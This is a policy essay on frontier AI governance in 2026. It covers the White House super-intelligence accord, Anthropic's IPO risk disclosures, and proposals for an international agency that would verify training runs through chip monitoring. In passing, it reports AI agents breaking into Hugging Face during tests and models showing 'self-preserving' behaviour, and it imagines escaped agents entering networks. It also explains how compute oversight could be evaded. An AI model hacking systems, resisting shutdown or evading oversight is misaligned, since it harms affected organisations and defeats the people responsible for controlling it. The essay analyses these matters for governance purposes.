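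On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies to have signed both this accord and the Paris Call.

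The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The company empowers staff to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
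3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the staff and from the auditor.

The first layer covers training, which many rules leave out, and responds directly to the summer's intrusions. The fourth, a committee of directors, could also matter because it lets worried employees and auditors bypass executives who want to launch. Duball relays a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. The committee's independence depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who obstruct him.

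The auditor checks only whether a company's controls work "as intended", meaning as the company intended, so it could certify weak controls. The company also chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies did promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could eventually include a common testing method. The auditor reports to the board, so the public and the government may never see the findings.

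A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start, and its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). But that same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. Each company's actions on that bill are a better guide to what it wants than its signature on the accord.

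California may be able to enforce part of the accord anyway. If Google writes its promise of an outside audit into its frontier framework, skipping the audit would violate SB 53. Even if Google leaves the promise out, it could not lawfully claim an audit that never took place, at least where the audit concerned catastrophic risk. The White House did not design the accord to work this way, and California would lose this means of enforcement if the administration succeeded in removing state laws.

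The government has so far followed up mostly with appointments and terminology. An order signed the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". Trump also mentioned a ten-member committee to oversee safety, without naming its members or explaining how it would work. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An official of that rank could ask companies for their audit reports but, unlike the Federal Trade Commission, would have no obvious legal power to demand them.

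### Pressure on other countries' rules

The United States has also tried to limit what foreign regulators ask of American companies. In April 2025 its mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for AI models in a letter to the European Commission. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminate against American technology companies. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return.

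American officials have a serious argument against strict European rules on frontier models. Nearly all the companies that bear the cost are American, but the Europeans who write the rules do not answer to American voters. A foreign regulator that collects details of a model's weaknesses could also leak them. But the AI Act applies to Mistral on the same terms as to OpenAI, and the Commission can hardly leave regulation to a company's home country when that country has no comparable law.

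Most of these threats concerned Europe's rules on online platforms and competition, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The Commission published the code despite the American objections and has begun to enforce the rules on AI models. The pressure may have more effect on how fully the EU uses its powers against American firms. A smaller country would probably give way sooner, because it has more to lose from a tariff and fewer customers to offer.

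### Did Anthropic's stock market listing create a duty to disclose AI risk?

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares worth $81.3 billion. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), published in WJLTA, a University of Washington law journal, had predicted that the first frontier AI company to go public would have to give a "legally enforceable accounting" of how it operates and what risks it poses.

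Anthropic did have to describe those risks to investors. The Associated Press, in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Anthropic warned that its models might take harmful actions without human intervention, and that AI could progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure, and that some models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour.

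Anthropic is legally accountable for these statements, whereas companies used to follow safety frameworks only by choice. People who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus contained a material untruth or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Anthropic must now also publish quarterly and annual reports. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If Anthropic knew of a serious escape by one of its agents and warned only that escapes "could" occur, it might be liable.

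But the duty depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important, a test that American securities law applies to every technology, according to WJLTA's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has yet to issue detailed guidance on AI. If an Anthropic agent broke into a government statistics portal and the company paid $5 million to settle, the payment would be about 0.03% of one quarter's revenue. Anthropic could probably stay silent unless the incident threatened a ban or a major contract. A separate rule gives listed companies four business days to report a material cyberattack, but it is mainly about attacks on their own systems, so it would not usually cover an attack by their model on someone else.

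A general warning also protects the company more than it informs the public. After ninety pages of warnings about possible disasters, an investor will find it hard to claim surprise, but an official still can't learn from them which model came close to a dangerous threshold or how it performed in a test. Alphabet and Meta have been subject to the same disclosure rules for years, and outsiders still learn more about their models from voluntary safety reports than from their filings with the regulator.

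Shareholders can do little with the information besides sell or sue. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. This limits the influence of investors who want the company to move faster as much as those who want more caution.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The prospectus is more conditional. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads it as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but ruling out a slowdown unless rivals join. An investor who sued over the promise would have to show that it was specific enough to be false, and courts usually dismiss claims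 based on broad statements of good intentions.

Anthropic could afford to keep it for a while. With the proceeds of the share sale, it has about three times the $69.8 billion it owes over the next 12 months, mostly for computing power. But it can meet its total commitments of about $895 billion only if sales keep growing for years. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, so it does not yet have to give public investors a similar account of its risks.

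## Proposals for an international agency with inspection powers

Officials in Brussels and Washington can force a frontier developer to hand over records, but no international body can. The UN's advisory body thought an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers might become necessary, but deferred the question. Researchers have drafted proposals for such agencies. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) distinguish a non-proliferation regime, which would stop the technology from spreading, a verification regime, which would let states develop it under inspection, and an international monopoly on the most advanced work. They judged it too soon to tell which was most feasible.

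### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines elements of national regulation with elements of AI equivalents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Belfield starts with national regulators because an international agency needs national rules to check.

Under his plan, a developer would notify its own government before any training run above a threshold of about 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's law. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch. The developer would report how it protects the model from theft, and the owners of large data centres would report how their chips are being used. Before a release, outside testers such as the safety institutes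 would examine the model, and the regulator could demand more tests or refuse permission.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that states follow agreed safeguards. Belfield wants it to grow out of the existing network of safety institutes. The institutes would evaluate models, governments would agree on safeguards at summits, and trial inspections of data centres would come only in the last phase.

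Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulatory system, which would give states a reason to seek certification. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would track it from owner to owner.

| Institution | Who checks whom | Information declared | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | The regulator checks developers and data-centre owners | Planned training runs, risks, security, chip use, safety tests | It can halt a run, impose sanctions, refuse a release and cut off the company's chips |
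| International AI Agency | The agency checks states | How each state regulates its developers | The state has no certificate |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Auditors check who holds advanced chips | Each chip's identity and owner | The state cannot import more chips |

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would jointly carry out the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded sites. It would change the companies' position most, because they would become partners in a government project instead of firms under inspection.

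On paper, the plan supplies seven of the eight powers that the existing declarations lack. It omits compensation because Belfield leaves liability law aside. But it gives nearly all the powers over companies to national regulators. The agency itself could not stop a training run in California and would depend on Congress to create an American regulator that could.

### An undeclared training run

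Suppose a developer in Norway starts a run of 10^26 operations without telling its regulator. One way to catch it, described by Belfield, is for an auditor to send a cryptographic challenge, a small mathematical puzzle, to randomly chosen chips in the data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

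Norway's regulator would order the developer to stop the run, and could also punish the data centre if its owner had known about it. If the regulator ignored the run, the agency could refuse to certify Norway's system, and Norwegian companies would lose access to new chips. A government whose industry depends on imported chips would probably act before that happened.

The threat hardly works if the developer is in San Francisco, and most frontier developers are in the United States. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, is American. Factories in Taiwan make them with Dutch machines, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply the United States, but both rely on American protection and would be very unlikely to try. The sanction is therefore strongest against states that have no frontier developer.

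### Counting chips and operations

Most proposals for verification rely on compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large clusters of chips are easier to find than data or algorithms, that suppliers can withhold chips, and that inspectors can measure what the chips do. Belfield adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three producers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each good under nuclear export controls.

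Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. By a rough calculation, a data centre with 30,000 of them would need at least 39 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, and about 96 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. An inspector who visited every month, counted the chips and checked how busy they had been could therefore spot such a run before it finished.

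An auditor doesn't have to check every chip. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a country's register have disappeared, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 have disappeared, the chance falls to 26%, but 100 chips are of little use for a frontier training run. This method can't detect chips that never entered the register, such as smuggled ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling chips are to working. Five of them monitor how people use compute.

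| Mechanism | Information it gives | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Type of chips, hours used, power drawn | One provider at a time; misses companies that own their chips | Available now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise | Available where the operator cooperates |
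| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting chips, and for what stated purpose | A customer can split a job among several providers | Near term |
| Electricity meters and heat images | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | A climate simulation can look much the same | Available for rough detection |
| Meters inside the chip | Number of operations performed | No working prototype | Years away |

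The software that classifies workloads has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but most of its alarms would be false if AI training jobs were rare. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training and the software is right 95% of the time about each kind, it will flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 other jobs. Inspectors would have to follow up 68 alarms to find 19 training runs, some of them legal.

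Meters inside the chip would be more reliable. In one design, thousands of security blocks each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case through which all data must pass. This is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the chip's existing counters, but engineers built those to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them.

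Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If the companies had begun in the spring of 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. He finds that, across his list, the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Because no chip can be proof against a determined state, he sensibly requires only that chips show signs of tampering, much as a broken seal does for the IAEA.

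### What chips cannot reveal

The number of operations is a proxy for danger, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years. A developer could then train it in the same time with fewer than 1,000 of the 30,000 chips. An agency could lower its threshold every year, but each time it would have to inspect many more companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

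A developer can also improve a model without a large new training run, by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or by adapting a finished model to a new purpose. Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical way to check whether companies have avoided a threshold in these ways or by spreading one run over several data centres. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough or if training no longer needed such concentrations of chips.

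Internal use is even harder to monitor, because a chip does similar work whether it answers a customer's question or runs an agent inside the laboratory. While OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face, an inspector with perfect meters would have seen only busy chips. Compute monitoring can find a hidden training run, but it cannot replace access to the company. To detect the break-in, an inspector would have needed the agents' logs and the authority to ask why staff had restarted the tests.

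Theft is another way to defeat inspection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop organised criminals or a disloyal employee. A state that stole a finished model would need far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

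The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an attractive model for AI because its oversight reaches private companies, including the owners of power stations. Frontier training, like uranium enrichment, needs large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide and equipment from a few suppliers. The IAEA's record also gives some reason to be patient with a new agency. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and states responded by agreeing to a protocol that gave inspectors wider access.

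Trained models and chips, however, differ from plutonium in ways that affect inspection. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, and plutonium cannot be copied. A trained model is a file that can be copied, so inspectors have nothing to recover once it leaks. The same chip can also do more each year as methods improve, whereas plutonium stays as dangerous as it was.

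A bigger difference is who must accept inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the sites they choose. An AI agency built on the same terms would have full access in countries such as Chile, but in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, it could inspect only the sites those governments chose to open.

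The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent, because each country let in the other's inspectors. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* recounts that the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and verified this through notifications, technical monitoring and visits. But it is easier to confirm that a missile has been destroyed than that a data centre is not training a dangerous model. The treaty also ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

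Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends an aviation analogy instead, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. This is true of most AI products, but it applies less well to an unreleased model with dangerous cyber skills, since its developer does restrict access. The UN's aviation agency also cannot ground an aircraft, so it offers no precedent for an inspectorate with real powers.

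### Proposals that would stop training

Belfield's agency would let frontier training continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further and proposes a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes would audit large training projects and could pause them if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes, which currently cannot delay a launch, would gain one of the strongest powers a regulator can have.

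Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of training and ban some kinds of research. The limits would last until development could proceed without what they regard as a risk of human extinction. People could keep using current AI systems. Compliance with a research ban would be especially hard to verify, since two people with a whiteboard can do some of the research.

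In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested building a limit on AI training into the chips. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but leave out operations that training needs. The pause might last ten years. Inspectors would have less to check, because the new chips could not be used for training. Chips already in data centres could still train models, so somebody would have to find and monitor millions of them or buy them back.

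### When restraint is the rational choice

Any of these plans needs the United States and China to take part. In a two-part proposal published by Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue that both should join. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The proposal continues in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*.

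An example with invented payoffs can show what must be true for that claim to hold. In the first version, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, racing together 1, and falling behind 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A second version adds a 25% chance that any race ends in an AI system nobody can control, which lowers both states' payoffs by 6, whoever built it.

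| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 1.5 | −0.75 |

A state now does better to hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if its rival races. With these numbers, a state should hold back once it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Verification is valuable because it makes each state more confident that the other will hold back.

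The result depends heavily on the 25% chance of disaster. If the chance is below 10%, racing alone is again worth more than mutual restraint, and no amount of inspection makes restraint attractive to a selfish government. So two governments can reason soundly and still refuse a treaty because they think the danger is small. In that case, the UN's scientific panel could matter more than an inspector.

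Penalties raise a similar problem. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* separates the decision to join a system from the decision to obey its rules, and finds that a larger fine deters cheating but may also keep participants away. If a violation is worth $1 billion to a company and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must exceed $5 billion to deter it. If inspectors also wrongly accuse honest companies 5% of the time, an honest member can expect to lose $250 million. With an 80% chance of detection, the fine need only exceed $1.25 billion, and the expected loss from false accusations falls to about $63 million. Better monitoring therefore reduces both the fine needed for deterrence and the risk to honest members, and an agency that can detect very little should not compensate with enormous fines.

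### Why neither Washington nor Beijing will accept it

Analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, consider enforceable terms politically untenable for the United States and China at present. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. They add that other governments are often more eager to obtain AI than to restrict it, and that companies have commercial reasons to resist verification.

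Their point about the United States holds for American models, but an American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model that attacks American hospitals. A government worried about that would need Beijing's cooperation. Their point about China applies fully to an agency that tests models. It is weaker against one that only checks whether chips are in use, which is why researchers have put so much effort into methods that reveal little. Even those methods are uncomfortable for governments. Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments may regard the total compute behind a model as a secret, and that China would have to accept oversight of smuggled chips.

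On 19 November 2026 President Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. The midterm elections that month changed Congress, but they changed the prospects for a treaty less. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats 56 of 100 Senate seats and thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to vote for it, and the Senate cannot consent to a treaty that the president has not negotiated. Wiblin suggests that stricter controls on chip exports would strengthen the American position in any talks. They might also push China to build its own supply faster, which would weaken any agreement enforced by cutting off access to chips.

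Trump has been willing to deal with Xi Jinping directly. Their September summit produced the incident channel and a regular exchange, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an escaped American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, for example, the incident channel could keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack.

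Each government can tell the other only about the AI incidents it knows of. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian analysis, notes that no federal law requires American developers to report incidents to Washington, and that the White House accord sets no deadline for doing so. China has wide powers over its companies but divides them among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work in institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If either government required its own developers to report incidents, the channel between the two countries would become more useful without any change to their agreement. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines with China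 and prepare verification measures.

The San Francisco Declaration, which protects AI supply chains without limiting developers, shows the kind of cooperation the United States does want. Chatham House sees the same preference in Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that Washington explicitly bases on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage. Yet a secure chips agreement would need much the same mechanisms. Governments that learn to trace chips to protect them could later trace them to limit their use, but nothing in the declaration commits them to doing so.

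Demand for rules is stronger outside the two great powers. Regroup Playbook reports that almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September raised AI. Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, while Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. A treaty among these states alone would bind very few frontier developers.

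### Build it now, or wait for the crisis

Leicht thinks that work on such institutions is mostly wasted until governments feel the need for them. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The arms race in warships continued for four years after the First World War, despite its cost and many good arguments against it. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

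Leicht also argues that a treaty takes years to negotiate, during which governments will change their minds about AI several times. If officials started with copyright and deepfakes, ministers would take over once AI became a question of jobs or national security, and they would reopen everything. The EU's AI Act almost failed in this way after ChatGPT made AI a subject for heads of government. Leicht expects the real agreements to come out of crisis meetings and to be narrow, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants researchers to keep short, separable proposals "in the drawer" for that moment. Chatham House also suspects that lasting rules will come only after a crisis.

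The reply is that having a treaty text ready would not supply the working chip meters needed to verify it. If a crisis in 2028 led leaders to agree overnight to limit training, they would have only billing records, electricity meters and a few trained inspectors. Each side would have to trust the other for years while engineers developed the remaining tools. The Iran nuclear deal, by comparison, relied on an inspectorate that had existed for almost sixty years. Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last, because the measures depend on a handful of companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that concentration is likely to decline.

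Much of this disagreement disappears if founding an agency is treated separately from developing the verification tools it would use. Leicht's evidence counts against founding an agency with full powers now, but he accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification. Prototypes can be funded and tested in a few willing data centres, and inspectors trained, without a treaty. This work would still be useful if governments' main fears changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly concluded in 2024 that some steps would be worthwhile under all three of their regimes. Paranoid governments might still not trust the tools, as Leicht warns, and only trials can show whether they would.

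Leicht's more recent essay, *Locked Down*, suggests another obstacle. It describes American officials who are considering restricting open models, limiting access to the most capable models, and handing AI policy to the intelligence agencies. A government that comes to treat its models as state secrets will have more control over its developers, but it will be even less willing to let foreign inspectors examine the models.

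### Developers who ask for a slower pace

Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories also backed coordination in 2026 by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Regroup Playbook, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research for their successors. The request is modest and sensible, because such tools take years to build and the signatories leave open when to use them. Many of them probably hold shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money.

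In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei calls for coordination among companies on the pace of progress and for global cooperation, as well as for embedded evaluators. Companies can do little of the first two alone, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products might break American competition law and would not bind a Chinese laboratory. Over the summer, Amodei backed a global standards body, Bill Gates backed a new global organisation for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed shared standards under American leadership. A standards body would write tests, but it would need governments to require companies to take them.

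On 30 November Amodei added a second part with five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog hostile to him, summarises several of them. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model, and the government could block its training as well as its release. Legislation would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. These powers are close to those Belfield gives national regulators, and they go well beyond anything in SB 53 or the White House accord.

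Hot Air objects that the rules would benefit Anthropic, which is already large and rich, by slowing its competitors, and that many of the available outside evaluators come from a movement with personal and financial ties to the company. The last point matters whatever Amodei's motives, because a tester who depends on one company's backers is poorly placed to judge its rivals. Having governments choose and pay the inspectors would largely solve this problem, and an international agency could add staff from countries with no frontier developer.

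Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Outsiders currently cannot verify the delay, but it is one of the few safety promises they could check with usage reports from a data centre.
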